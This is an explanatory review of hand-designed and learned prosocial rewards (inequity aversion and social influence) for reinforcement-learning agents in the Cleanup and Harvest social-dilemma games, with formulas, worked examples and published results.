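# Evolved and hand-designed prosocial rewards in populations of learning agents

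## Social dilemmas and the two games used to test agents

A prosocial reward is a term that a designer or an evolutionary process adds to a learning agent's reward so that the agent acts in ways that benefit others. It is used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn at once in a shared environment. Agents that each maximise only their own reward tend to use up shared resources and leave shared work undone, and researchers have looked for additions to the reward that prevent this. Some wrote the extra reward by hand, using economics as a model, while others let it evolve by selecting for how well whole groups did. Much of the work comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and much of it uses the same two grid-based video games, Cleanup and Harvest, in which players earn points by eating apples.

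### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, acts and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm makes the actions that preceded higher reward more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the reinforcement-learning experiments on Cleanup and Harvest, the policy is a neural network.

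The algorithm does not chase the next reward alone. It tries to raise the expected sum of all future rewards, where each step of delay shrinks a reward by a discount factor γ:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) set the discount factor γ to 0.99 in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, so their agents valued an apple 200 steps away at about 0.13 of an apple now.

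A Markov game is the same arrangement with several agents. The current state and all the agents' actions determine the probability of each possible next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Learning is harder because the environment changes from each agent's point of view as the others learn, a problem Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) call non-stationarity in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*. The simplest learners ignore this and treat the other agents as part of the environment.

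The reward that the game itself pays is the extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is a further term computed inside the agent, and the learning algorithm then works on the total:

total reward = extrinsic reward + intrinsic reward

Researchers judge the outcome by the extrinsic part of the reward, so an agent can do well on the reward that shapes its learning while collecting hardly any apples.

### When a game counts as a social dilemma

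In the classic two-player version, each player chooses once between cooperating and defecting. There are four possible payoffs: R for each player if both cooperate, P for each if both defect, S for a lone cooperator and T for the defector who exploits one. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, adopt a standard set of conditions. Mutual cooperation must pay more than mutual defection (R > P) and more than being exploited (R > S). It must also beat taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Finally there must be a reason to defect. Greed is the case T > R, where exploiting a cooperator pays more than joining in. Fear is the case P > S, where defecting against a defector pays more than being its victim. The three textbook games differ in which of these is present:

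| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear |

Grid games have no single action for cooperating. Eating an apple does little harm in a thick patch, but eating the last one kills the patch. Leibo and colleagues therefore label whole policies as cooperative or defecting. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two non-overlapping sets of policies, one of each kind, whose long-run payoffs satisfy the social dilemma inequalities. They form the sets by setting thresholds on a continuous measure of behavior, which in their game Gathering was how often a policy fired a beam that removed the rival from play. Policies between the thresholds belong to neither set, so whether a game counts as a dilemma depends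 partly on where the researchers set the thresholds.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the definition to any number of players N. Write C(k) for what an agent earns by cooperating when k of its co-players cooperate, and D(k) for what it earns by defecting in the same company. (Their own notation counts all cooperators, which leaves one condition referring to the payoff of cooperators in a group that has none. Counting co-players avoids this.) The conditions are then:

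- C(N−1) > D(0): universal cooperation pays more than universal defection.
- C(N−1) > C(0): cooperating among cooperators pays more than cooperating alone.
- Fear, meaning D(k) > C(k) when k is small, or greed, meaning D(k) > C(k) when k is large, or both.

A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots C and D as two curves, with k along the horizontal axis. Wherever the D curve lies above the C curve, a selfish agent gains by defecting. This gap is called fear at the left end and greed at the right end. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, C runs from 0 to 3 and D from 1 to 4. D is higher throughout, so selfish players end up at the left end, where all defect and each earns 1, although each would earn 3 if all cooperated. In the Stag Hunt, C runs from 0 to 4 and D from 1 to 3. The curves cross, and an agent that expects cooperation does best to cooperate too.

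Researchers can't derive these curves from a grid game's rules, so they measure them. Hughes and colleagues trained agents in modified versions of the two games. In Harvest, they created cooperators by stopping some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they created free-riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the rest a small share of the group's reward so that they would clean. Both games met the conditions for a social dilemma. The check is worth repeating whenever a game's settings change. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) includes it because the human and simulated versions of the game had different settings.

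*SocialJax* (2025), a suite of social-dilemma games that includes Harvest and Cleanup, identifies a different motive for defecting in each. In its three Harvest variants the motive is fear, because a defector typically takes the last apple in a patch and the others then gain nothing from their restraint. In its version of Cleanup the motive is greed. At least three agents must clean before apples grow, but once enough of them do, an agent earns more by staying among the apples.

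*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which the group's total must rise whenever an agent switches from defecting to cooperating. Read literally, this definition excludes a game with that threshold, because when three cleaners are needed, the first adds nothing to the total.

A sequential social dilemma is intertemporal if defection is an agent's best choice over a short enough horizon, whatever the other agents do. The harm to the group comes later. Cleanup and Harvest are both intertemporal.

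### The rules of Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes et al. and Wang et al. used versions in which five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, and each sees only a window of 15 by 15 cells. Each apple an agent collects adds 1 to its reward. Any agent can fire a fining beam at another, which takes 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's. No agent receives the lost reward, so each fine lowers the group's total by 51.

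Cleanup has an apple field and a body of water some distance away that feeds it. Waste appears in the water with probability 0.5 per step until it covers 40% of the surface, at which point no apples grow. Below 40%, apple growth rises linearly as the waste falls. (Hughes and colleagues give the spawning probability as 0.125x, with x the "saturation" of the river. Taken literally, this would make apples grow faster in dirtier water, so x presumably measures how far the river is from saturation.) Each episode starts with the waste just past the limit, so no apples grow until an agent cleans the water, and cleaning itself gives no reward.

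In Harvest the apples regrow by themselves, at a rate that depends on how many other apples remain within two grid moves:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

When an agent takes one apple from a dense patch, another soon replaces it, but if agents strip the patch bare, no apples grow there for the rest of the episode. Under a sustainable policy, agents pick from the dense regions and leave the apples that link one patch to the next.

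Economists would call Cleanup a public goods dilemma, because somebody has to give something up to provide a benefit everyone shares. They would call Harvest a commons dilemma, because everyone has to forgo a gain to preserve a shared resource. To cooperate in Cleanup, a learning agent must find and perform a laborious sequence of actions, while in Harvest it only has to leave food where it is.

The games' settings vary between studies. The original Harvest had twelve agents, and its beam removed the target for 25 steps instead of fining it. Melting Pot, a widely used suite of multi-agent games, has seven agents in both games. Raw apple counts from different papers are therefore not comparable.

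### Why selfish learners fail

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced Harvest in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* and first trained a single agent in it. The map was small enough that even a player moving at random would sometimes eat every apple. The agent learned to harvest efficiently and sustainably.

For about 900 episodes, twelve agents on a larger map got better at finding apples, and the apples held out. Then the agents became so efficient that they emptied the map halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. Their harvests began to recover around episode 1,500 because they learned to shoot each other with the time-out beam, which left fewer agents collecting apples at any moment. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much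 less sustainable policies.

Willis and colleagues added players one at a time to the Melting Pot version to find where the change sets in. With two to four selfish learners the group did well in all five training runs, and with five to seven it collapsed. Their explanation is that the agent that eats an apple gets all of the benefit, while the whole group shares the loss of regrowth. Suppose that eating one apple too early means the group loses three later ones. In a group of two, the eater's share of the loss is 1.5 apples, more than it gained, but in a group of five its share is only 0.6, so it comes out ahead.

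This is the collective-action problem. Even an agent that foresaw the collapse perfectly could not prevent it by holding back, because the others would eat what it left.

A learner also faces the problem of temporal credit assignment, which is connecting an act with consequences that arrive much later. Eating an apple gives a reward of 1 immediately. The resulting shortage of apples appears perhaps hundreds of steps later, when discounting has reduced its weight and several other agents have eaten from the same patch. Perolat and colleagues' lone agent faced the same delay and coped with it. In Harvest, then, the delay seems to be too much for the learner only when other agents are present, because its own share of the harm is small and hard to distinguish from the noise they create.

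The learning problem is worse in Cleanup, because an agent must discover the benefit of cleaning by chance before it can weigh the cost. Willis and colleagues report that with the standard settings, waste builds up faster than one agent can clear it. When they tuned their algorithm with a single player, they capped the waste so that any cleaning would make some apples grow. They then started the group's training from an agent that already knew how to clean. Without such help, a group may never clean because its agents haven't discovered that cleaning has any effect, rather than because they have learned to free-ride.

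Hughes and colleagues trained plain selfish learners as a baseline, and these learners failed to reach a good collective outcome in either game. Added rewards have raised cooperation compared with such baselines.

Much more capable agents also struggle. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested eight large language models on extended versions of both games with hidden rules to discover. In teams of five copies of one model, every team eventually exhausted the apples in the Harvest variant, and fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning in the Cleanup variant. In mixed teams, a single cooperative agent could keep the water clean in Cleanup, to its own disadvantage, but could not stop the apples from running out in Harvest. These models act on prompts and notes instead of training on the game's reward, and each faced only three sampled configurations per game, so the results are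 not directly comparable with those of trained agents. They are still evidence against attributing the depletion to small neural networks.

### Measuring a group and comparing its members

Individual reward is a poor guide to how a group is doing, since agents can become more skilful while everyone gets fewer apples. Studies repeatedly use three measures of group performance, all of which originate with Perolat and colleagues.

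Collective return is the sum of all agents' extrinsic rewards over an episode. (Hughes and colleagues divide it by the episode's length in their formula, which changes the scale but not the ranking of groups with equally long episodes.) Fines reduce the total, so a group that eats many apples but punishes heavily can score badly.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the agents' returns. With Rᵢ for the return of agent i:

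equality = 1 − (sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all ordered pairs) / (2N × sum of all Rᵢ)

A value of 1 means that all agents earned the same. If one agent in a group of five takes everything, the value is 0.2. The formula is meant for positive returns, so a round of heavy fines can push the value outside its normal range.

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. A group that eats steadily through 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that eats everything in the first 200 steps scores about 100 or less.

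This report compares the prosocial rewards using one example, in which five agents play Cleanup. Agent A eats an apple every 5 steps. B, C and D each eat one every 10 steps. E cleans the water and eats none. Over a whole episode at these rates, without fines, A earns 200, B, C and D earn 100 each, and E earns 0. The collective return is 500 and the equality is 0.68.

Several of the rewards require agents to compare their earnings while the game is still going on. Comparing them step by step would be useless, because on most steps nobody eats, and whoever has just eaten would look rich for an instant. Hughes and colleagues solved this with a smoothed reward, a running total that decays:

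smoothed reward now = decay × smoothed reward one step ago + reward now

Wang and colleagues set the decay to 0.975, so an apple loses half its weight in about 27 steps. If an agent eats at a steady rate, its total settles around 40 times that rate, because 1 / (1 − 0.975) = 40. A eats one apple every 5 steps, so its total stays around 8, slightly higher just after a meal and slightly lower just before the next. The totals for B, C and D stay around 4, and E's stays at 0.

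The smoothed reward depends only on the rewards an agent has received, not on what it did to get them. E's would also be zero if E had done nothing all episode, but a single fine would lower A's from 8 to about −42.

### Altruistic behaviour and altruistic motive

In this literature, "altruism" can refer to a behaviour or a motive. Altruistic behaviour benefits others and leaves the actor worse off, whatever its motive. E's cleaning is altruistic in this sense, since E goes without apples while the other four eat. An altruistic motive is valuing another's good for its own sake. Wang and colleagues use the phrase "altruistic behavior" in their title. According to Du and colleagues, altruism in multi-agent learning more broadly means that an agent cares about the wellbeing of others, whether or not this leaves the agent worse off, and in practice this means mixing some of the group's reward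 into the agent's own. That is closer to a motive, though it is an open question whether a term in a reward formula amounts to valuing anyone's good.

Altruistic behaviour and a reward that depends on others' outcomes can easily occur without each other. Suppose a designer gives agent E an intrinsic bonus for every cell of waste it clears. E gives up apples and the others benefit, so the behaviour is altruistic, but nothing in E's reward refers to the others. Or suppose the others penalise E whenever it comes near the apples. E still cleans and they still eat, but cleaning now leaves E better off than approaching the apples, so its behaviour is hardly altruistic once the penalties are counted. Conversely, an agent whose reward rises with its neighbours' apples might never have to give up anything for them, if it plays a game in which whatever helps them helps it too.

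An agent that cleans for the bonus and an agent that cleans because its reward includes the others' apples could produce the same collective return of 500. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the game, for instance by cutting the link between clean water and apples, and see which one keeps cleaning. This test is imperfect because a policy that has stopped learning may continue the cleaning it learned before the change.

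## Penalties for unequal rewards

Hughes and colleagues compared their selfish learners with agents whose reward fell whenever earnings in the group were unequal. They took the idea from behavioural economics, where Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) had used it to explain why people cooperate in some laboratory games and hardly at all in others.

### Envy and guilt in a one-off game

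The puzzle came from public goods experiments, in which each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pool. Each dollar in the pool returns m dollars to every player, contributor or not. Because m is less than 1, contributors lose money on each dollar they put in, but m is large enough that the group as a whole gains. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 73% of the 1,042 subjects contributed nothing in the final round, as selfish players would. Yet when players in one experiment could pay to reduce each other's earnings, about 80% contributed everything. Selfish players would behave the same way in both versions, because none of them would pay to punish anyone.

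Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people subtract two penalties from their own payoff:

utility of i = xᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is player i's payoff, and both sums run over the other N − 1 players. The α term penalizes player i for earning less than others (disadvantageous inequity aversion), and the β term penalizes it for earning more (advantageous inequity aversion). The terms are usually called envy and guilt for short, but these names are not claims about feelings when the player is a neural network. Each player compares its own payoff with every other player's but ignores differences among the others' payoffs.

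The weights determine which trades a player would accept. With one other player and β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player. With β = 1, the player would throw the dollar away just to shrink its lead. Fehr and Schmidt found this implausible and required β to be below 1, but they put no upper limit on α. At α = 4, a player who is behind would give up a dollar to cost the other player $1.25.

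They also assumed that α is at least as large as β, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. The evidence on this is mixed. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) fitted both weights to people's choices and found that guilt was larger than envy for 68% of participants. Guilt averaged 0.26 and envy 0.02, with wide variation between individuals.

The model's predictions for the public goods game depend on whether players can punish each other. Without punishment, a player contributes only if m + β is at least 1, since each dollar contributed returns m dollars to the player and relieves at most β worth of guilt. Players with a lower sum free-ride, and a few of them are enough to stop the rest, who would suffer from envy if they kept contributing. In a group of five with m = 0.5, two such free-riders end all contributions.

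If players can punish each other, a single player can get the whole group to contribute fully. This enforcer must be willing to contribute when the others do, and removing one dollar from a free-rider must cost the enforcer less than α / ((N − 1)(1 + α)) dollars, which is about $0.21 for a group of five with α = 5. In Cleanup and Harvest, an agent that uses the fining beam loses only 0.02 points for each point it removes. The formula applies to a game played once, so it can't establish what learning agents will do, but it suggests that many players must feel guilt to sustain contributions, while one envious player may be enough if punishing others takes little from the punisher.

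### Comparing smoothed rewards

The original formula needs a final payoff for each player. For grid games, Hughes and colleagues replaced the payoffs inside the two penalties with smoothed rewards, written e:

intrinsic reward of i = −α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Each agent receives this amount at every step and can observe every player's smoothed reward. The researchers tried a range of weights and got the best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

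In the five-agent Cleanup example, A is ahead of B, C and D by 4 each and ahead of E by 8, a total of 20. Its guilt is therefore 0.05/4 × 20 = 0.25 per step. E is behind the others by the same total, so its envy would be 5/4 × 20 = 25 per step.

| Agent | Smoothed reward | Apples per step | Guilt per step | Envy per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B, C, D | 4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5 |
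| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

The whole group eats only half an apple per step, so E's envy is fifty times the group's income.

The guilt weight of 0.05 is much smaller, but smoothing magnifies its effect. An apple adds 1 to A's smoothed reward, and this addition shrinks over later steps but counts at each one, for a total of 40. While A is ahead of everyone, one more apple therefore adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 to its total guilt penalty, or about 1.4 if later steps are discounted at 0.99 each. Either figure exceeds the reward of 1 from the apple. In the one-off model, this corresponds to a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt excluded for people.

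### Results in Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and tested guilt and envy separately.

When all five agents in Cleanup had the guilt penalty, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more reward than selfish learners did. The envy penalty brought no improvement in this game.

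In Harvest, five guilty agents did only slightly better than selfish ones. Envy produced a much larger improvement, even when only one agent in five had it. The envious agent fined the others for overharvesting, and the apples lasted longer. However, each fine had to save more than 51 apples to make up for the points it destroyed. The researchers call the result grossly inefficient, because the group ate many more apples but lost a huge part of the gain to fines. They compare this with laboratory experiments in which people also spend heavily on punishing each other.

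Guilt avoids that waste but fails when too few agents have it. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable". If only A has guilt and eats less because of it, B, C and D can eat what A leaves, and nothing in their rewards discourages them.

A referee raised this problem in the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published with the paper, asking whether guilt is a bad idea if a designer controls only some of the agents in an environment. Learning whether such a reward could evolve also requires knowing what each type of agent earns in a mixed group. The paper's graphs give only totals for whole groups, so they can't show whether the lone enforcer in Harvest does better or worse than the agents it fines. A second referee thought the results looked cherry-picked and doubted they would hold beyond the selected games, but raised the paper's score after the authors replied.

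### Why each penalty works in one game

According to Hughes and colleagues, the penalties help mainly because they arrive early. A defector's smoothed reward rises above the others' as soon as it starts to eat more, long before the apples run short. Guilt then immediately penalises the defector, while envy penalises its neighbours, who respond by fining the defector.

The researchers tested this by delaying the intrinsic reward. Delayed guilt no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer raised apple consumption in Harvest. If the penalties worked only by changing each policy's total reward over an episode, a delay should have mattered much less, since the agents still received them. The test is good evidence that timing matters, but it doesn't show that the penalty has to depend on inequality, because any prompt penalty for overharvesting might have worked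 as well.

The two games favour different penalties, which timing alone can't explain. The researchers point to what an agent has to learn in each. In Cleanup, a guilty agent soon learns that cleaning reduces its penalty, because clean water means more apples for the others. A fine penalises a free-rider in the apple field without making cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents must learn to hold back. Guilt is a noisy signal for this because the gaps between agents depend on the constantly changing layout of apples, while a fine penalises an agent when and where it overharvests.

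They also give a more formal argument, using a simplified Schelling diagram for a large group over a short period. A cooperator earns c and a defector earns d, with d > c. If a share s of the group cooperates, a defector earns (d − c)s more than the average. Guilt reduces its payoff to

d − β(d − c)s

while cooperators, who are behind, feel no guilt and still get c. Cooperation pays better once βs is greater than 1. Hughes and colleagues ask only that the weight be positive, but s can't exceed 1, so β has to. Taken at face value, 0.05 would never be enough. With the smoothing from the example it acts like a weight of about 2, and defection stops paying once more than half of the group cooperates. Guilt can thus preserve cooperation that is already common, but it can't start it from nothing.

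Envy works from the other end. A cooperator earns (d − c)(1 − s) less than the average, and this gap is largest when almost everyone defects. Suppose that envy and the fines it provokes lower each payoff in proportion to the gap, by a factor p for cooperators and a larger factor q for defectors. Cooperation then pays better when

(q − p)(1 − s) > 1

If q − p is 3, for example, an agent earns more by cooperating until two thirds of the group cooperates, and more by defecting beyond that point. Fines can therefore move a group away from universal defection, though some agents will still defect.

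The researchers connect this with the order in which agents learn. In Cleanup, early learning produces several cooperators, so guilt can preserve cooperation that already exists. In Harvest, agents learn to defect first, so an envious agent has defectors to fine. This fits all four results. The weakest step is that the argument assumes, rather than derives, that defectors suffer more from the fines (q > p). The researchers suggest, plausibly, that enforcers leave each other alone for fear of retaliation, and that an agent keeping out of an enforcer's way may harvest less.

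### Inequity aversion and concern for others

An agent that feels guilt gives things up when others have less, which looks like concern for them. Hughes and colleagues examined this behaviour in three smaller games, modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Most people in such experiments give between 10% and 50%. In the grid versions, two agents collect apples in separate rooms, and one of them has a button:

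| Game | Apples at the start | Effect of the button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dictate apples | all in the left room | moves the left agent's remaining apples to the right room |
| Give apples | twice as many in the left room | adds apples on the right at no cost to the left agent |
| Take apples | twice as many in the left room | lets the right agent remove the left agent's remaining apples |

Pressing the button never brings the presser an apple, and selfish agents did not press it in any of the three games. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often in Give apples and in Dictate apples, where they could only lose apples by doing so. Envious agents pressed it in Take apples, where doing so left the other agent with fewer apples and gained them nothing.

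Take apples shows that envy isn't concern for others. The two-player formula gives the reason. For a player who is behind, it rearranges to

(1 + α) × own payoff − α × other's payoff

so anything that hurts the other player raises this player's utility. For a player who is ahead, it becomes

(1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff

Guilt, the penalty for earning more than the other player, makes a player value the other's gains, as an altruist would. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) models pure altruism as a player's own payoff plus a fixed, non-negative multiple of the other's. Guilt resembles altruism only until the other player catches up, when the penalty disappears.

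An agent can also reduce its guilt in a way that helps nobody. Suppose that A, in the Cleanup example, eats half as many apples and nobody picks up the ones it leaves. Its guilt falls from 0.25 to 0.05 per step. It loses 0.1 apples per step, but its total reward rises from −0.05 to 0.05. The group's equality improves from 0.68 to 0.80, while its collective return drops from 500 to 400. A could also reduce its guilt by cleaning, and the trained agents in Cleanup did learn to clean, but the formula rewards both solutions.

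E can reduce its envy by fining A. The fine costs E 1 point, but it puts A far behind E and immediately cuts E's penalty from 25 to 18.75. The group ends up with fewer points and no extra apples. Everyone may benefit if E's fines eventually teach the others to harvest sustainably, but E has an incentive to fine A whether or not that happens.

None of the three button games separates guilt from altruism, because the guilty agent's button always gives the other agent something. A button that only destroyed the presser's own surplus would separate them. An agent with a large enough guilt weight would press it, but an altruist would have no reason to. Fehr and Schmidt describe a similar case for people. Several sellers compete to offer a buyer a split of some surplus, and the seller whose offer the buyer accepts may then withdraw it, leaving everyone with nothing. A seller who values any gain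 to others never withdraws the offer, but an inequity-averse seller with the smaller share may prefer to destroy the whole surplus.

Some evidence suggests that learning agents do level down in this way. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of inequity-averse agents in a version of Cleanup where the cleaning beam failed half the time. These pairs shared their earnings more evenly than selfish pairs, with an equality of 0.60 against 0.34. However, they cleaned no more, and their combined reward was hardly higher, at 0.14 per step against 0.12, which shows that equality can increase without more cooperation. Wei and colleagues attribute the greater equality mostly to the free-rider leaving some apples for its partner. In two-player Harvest, inequity-averse agents earned slightly less than selfish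 ones. These results don't overturn the original ones, because the inequity-averse agents served as the baseline for a rival method and were tested in pairs rather than groups of five.

### Revisions of the model

Wei and colleagues changed the formula so that it still favours equality but never favours a loss. For two agents with positive returns, each agent maximises

(w × own^ρ + (1 − w) × other's^ρ)^(1/ρ)

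where w is the weight on itself and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. With their Cleanup settings of w = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, returns of 4 and 4 are worth 4 to an agent, while 8 for itself and 0 for the other are worth only about 0.02. But cutting its own 8 to 4 while the other still has 0 would make things worse, since the value rises with each agent's return. They also applied the formula to future returns, whereas the smoothed reward looks back at past ones. In nine of ten runs of the harder Cleanup, both agents became regular cleaners, compared with two of ten under inequity aversion. Because the new formula also gives weight to the other's gains, the improvement can't be put down to a better measure of fairness alone.

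Another problem arises when agents can't earn equally even if they behave alike. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, built a ten-player Harvest in which an apple was worth 0.5 to five of the agents and 1.5 to the other five. With the original penalties, the low earners received heavy envy penalties for falling behind, even though the others had done nothing wrong. They stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), inequity-averse agents also did poorly in a four-player Harvest where two agents started farther from the apples.

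Demir and colleagues rescaled each agent's smoothed reward to its own range before comparing it with the others':

(e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

With rescaled rewards, two agents that each earn half their usual best count as equal, whatever an apple is worth to each. Some types of agent also received larger penalties than others, and estimates that agents update and pass on when they meet replaced global knowledge of everyone's rewards. With all three changes, both types of agent kept harvesting and removed each other from play less often. However, the rescaling formula is undefined for E, the agent that gives up the most in the Cleanup example, because E has never earned anything and its highest and lowest values are both zero. An agent that others have exploited from the start could also look well off compared with its own poor record.

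The best weights also depend heavily on the game. For Harvest, Demir and colleagues chose α = 3 and β = 0.05, close to the original values. For Coins, a two-player game in which a player harms the other by taking its coins, they chose α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, which gives guilt the larger weight. A designer would have to search for the weights again for a new game.

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to set the weight from human data instead, and also redefined guilt. In their game, one of two agents chooses between a safe payoff and a gamble on behalf of both. If it gambles and its partner gets less than the gamble's average payoff, the chooser receives a penalty proportional to the shortfall. The researchers estimated the weight, 1.118, from the reported happiness of 40 people who had faced similar choices. Agents trained with it chose the safe option 46% of the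 time, compared with 48% for people and 10% for agents without guilt. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimated weight was not statistically different from zero (p = 0.44) and the researchers used only one random seed.

This version stops the chooser from reducing its guilt by lowering its own payoff, because the penalty depends only on what the partner gets. But choosing the safe option removes the penalty, however little the partner gets from it, so the chooser can avoid guilt without making its partner better off.

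## Rewards for influencing what other agents do

Inequity aversion requires an agent to know or estimate what the others earn. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) proposed a reward that depends only on what the others do. An agent earns it when its action changes the probabilities of another agent's actions. The researchers expected this reward to improve coordination and tested it with groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest, using the same learning algorithm as Hughes and colleagues.

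### Comparing an action with its alternatives

The reward compares what an agent did with what it could have done instead. For agent A and a neighbour B, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take the probability of each of B's possible actions, given what A actually did.
2. Replace A's action with each of the others it could have taken in the same situation, and work out B's probabilities again.
3. Average B's probabilities over all of A's possible actions, weighting each by how likely A was to choose it.
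4. Measure how far B's probabilities given A's actual action are from this average.

Written as a formula, with b standing for an action of B's and p(b) for its averaged probability:

influence of A on B = Σ p(b | A's action) × ln( p(b | A's action) / p(b) )

This measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they become more different. A's influence reward is the sum of these divergences over all the agents it can influence. Its total reward is a weighted sum of the influence reward and the apples it collects.

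Suppose that B goes right with probability 0.8 if A moves and 0.2 if A stays, and otherwise goes left. If A does each half the time, B's averaged probability of going right is 0.5. Moving then earns A

0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19

and staying earns the same. If B ignored A, both would earn 0. If B's direction depended entirely on what A did, both would earn ln 2, or about 0.69.

The reward also depends on A's own habits, because they determine the average:

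| How often A moves | Reward for moving | Reward for staying | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

The average influence reward is the mutual information between A's action and B's, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. Mutual information is the same in both directions, whereas the influence reward credits a particular action of A's. Jaques and colleagues chose the influence reward because they expected that crediting particular actions would make it easier for A to learn which ones had an effect.

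They describe the reward as a social form of empowerment, an older idea for motivating single agents. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) defines empowerment as the most information that an agent's actions could carry about the future state of the world. The influence reward replaces the future state with another agent's action, and measures the information the agent's actions actually carry rather than the most they could. In the example, A's empowerment over B's next action is 0.19 however often A moves, because A could always switch to moving half the time, but its influence reward falls to zero if it always moves.

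In the Cleanup example, agent E earns no influence reward if it cleans the water at every step, even though the other four agents could not eat without it. Pausing now and then would hardly help, because the reward counts only E's immediate effect on the others' actions, and cleaner water changes what they do only once new apples have grown. The influence reward is therefore not given for contributing to the group, and if it makes agents cooperate, it must do so indirectly.

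### Three versions and their results

In the basic version, only some agents receive the influence reward. These influencers choose their actions first, and the other agents see those actions before choosing their own, even when the influencers are outside their usual field of view. The training program reads the other agents' action probabilities directly from their policy networks. Results were best with one influencer in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

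In the message version, every agent also sends a symbol at each step, which all the others receive one step later. The symbols have no built-in meaning. Each agent has one policy for moving, which learns only from apples and fines, and another for sending symbols, which receives the influence reward. In Cleanup, the sending policy worked best when it learned only from the influence reward.

The third version doesn't require access to other agents' policies. Each agent trains a second network to predict what the others will do next, given their last actions and its own view of the map, and uses these predictions to estimate its influence. Because poor predictions make the reward noisy, an agent is rewarded only for influencing agents it can see. The researchers note that this may encourage agents to stay close together.

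The final collective returns were:

| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selfish baseline | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, direct access to policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

All three versions outperformed the selfish baseline in both games. Each also outperformed comparison agents that had the same addition (visible actions, a message channel or a prediction network) but no influence reward, so the additions alone don't explain the gains.

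Jaques and colleagues stress that their agents outperformed inequity-averse ones without seeing anyone's rewards. At least one version did so in each game, but no single version did so in both. The learned model, the only version agents can train independently, had the best score in Cleanup but fell well short of inequity aversion in Harvest. The two versions that did best in Harvest relied on access to other agents' policies during training, which is at least as demanding as seeing their rewards.

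### Signalling where the apples are

Jaques and colleagues looked at recordings of high-scoring groups to find out how influence had led to cooperation. In one Cleanup group with a single influencer, the other agents wandered about while waiting for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only to go after an apple. An agent that couldn't see the apples could tell that there was one nearby when the influencer moved, and an agent cleaning the river could tell that no apples had grown yet when the influencer stood still. Jaques and colleagues compare this with the waggle dance of bees, and they saw something similar in Harvest.

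The formula explains why an agent might learn this. Other agents have no reason to react to an influencer that wanders at random, and an influencer that always does the same thing gets no influence reward even if they do react. Moving only for apples makes its actions varied and informative. The influencer still collects the apples it moves towards, so it gives up little by signalling, which makes this coordination rather than altruism.

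In the best setting for the basic version in Cleanup, the influenced agents also received a share of the influence reward, so they had a reason to react to the influencer beyond any apples it led them to.

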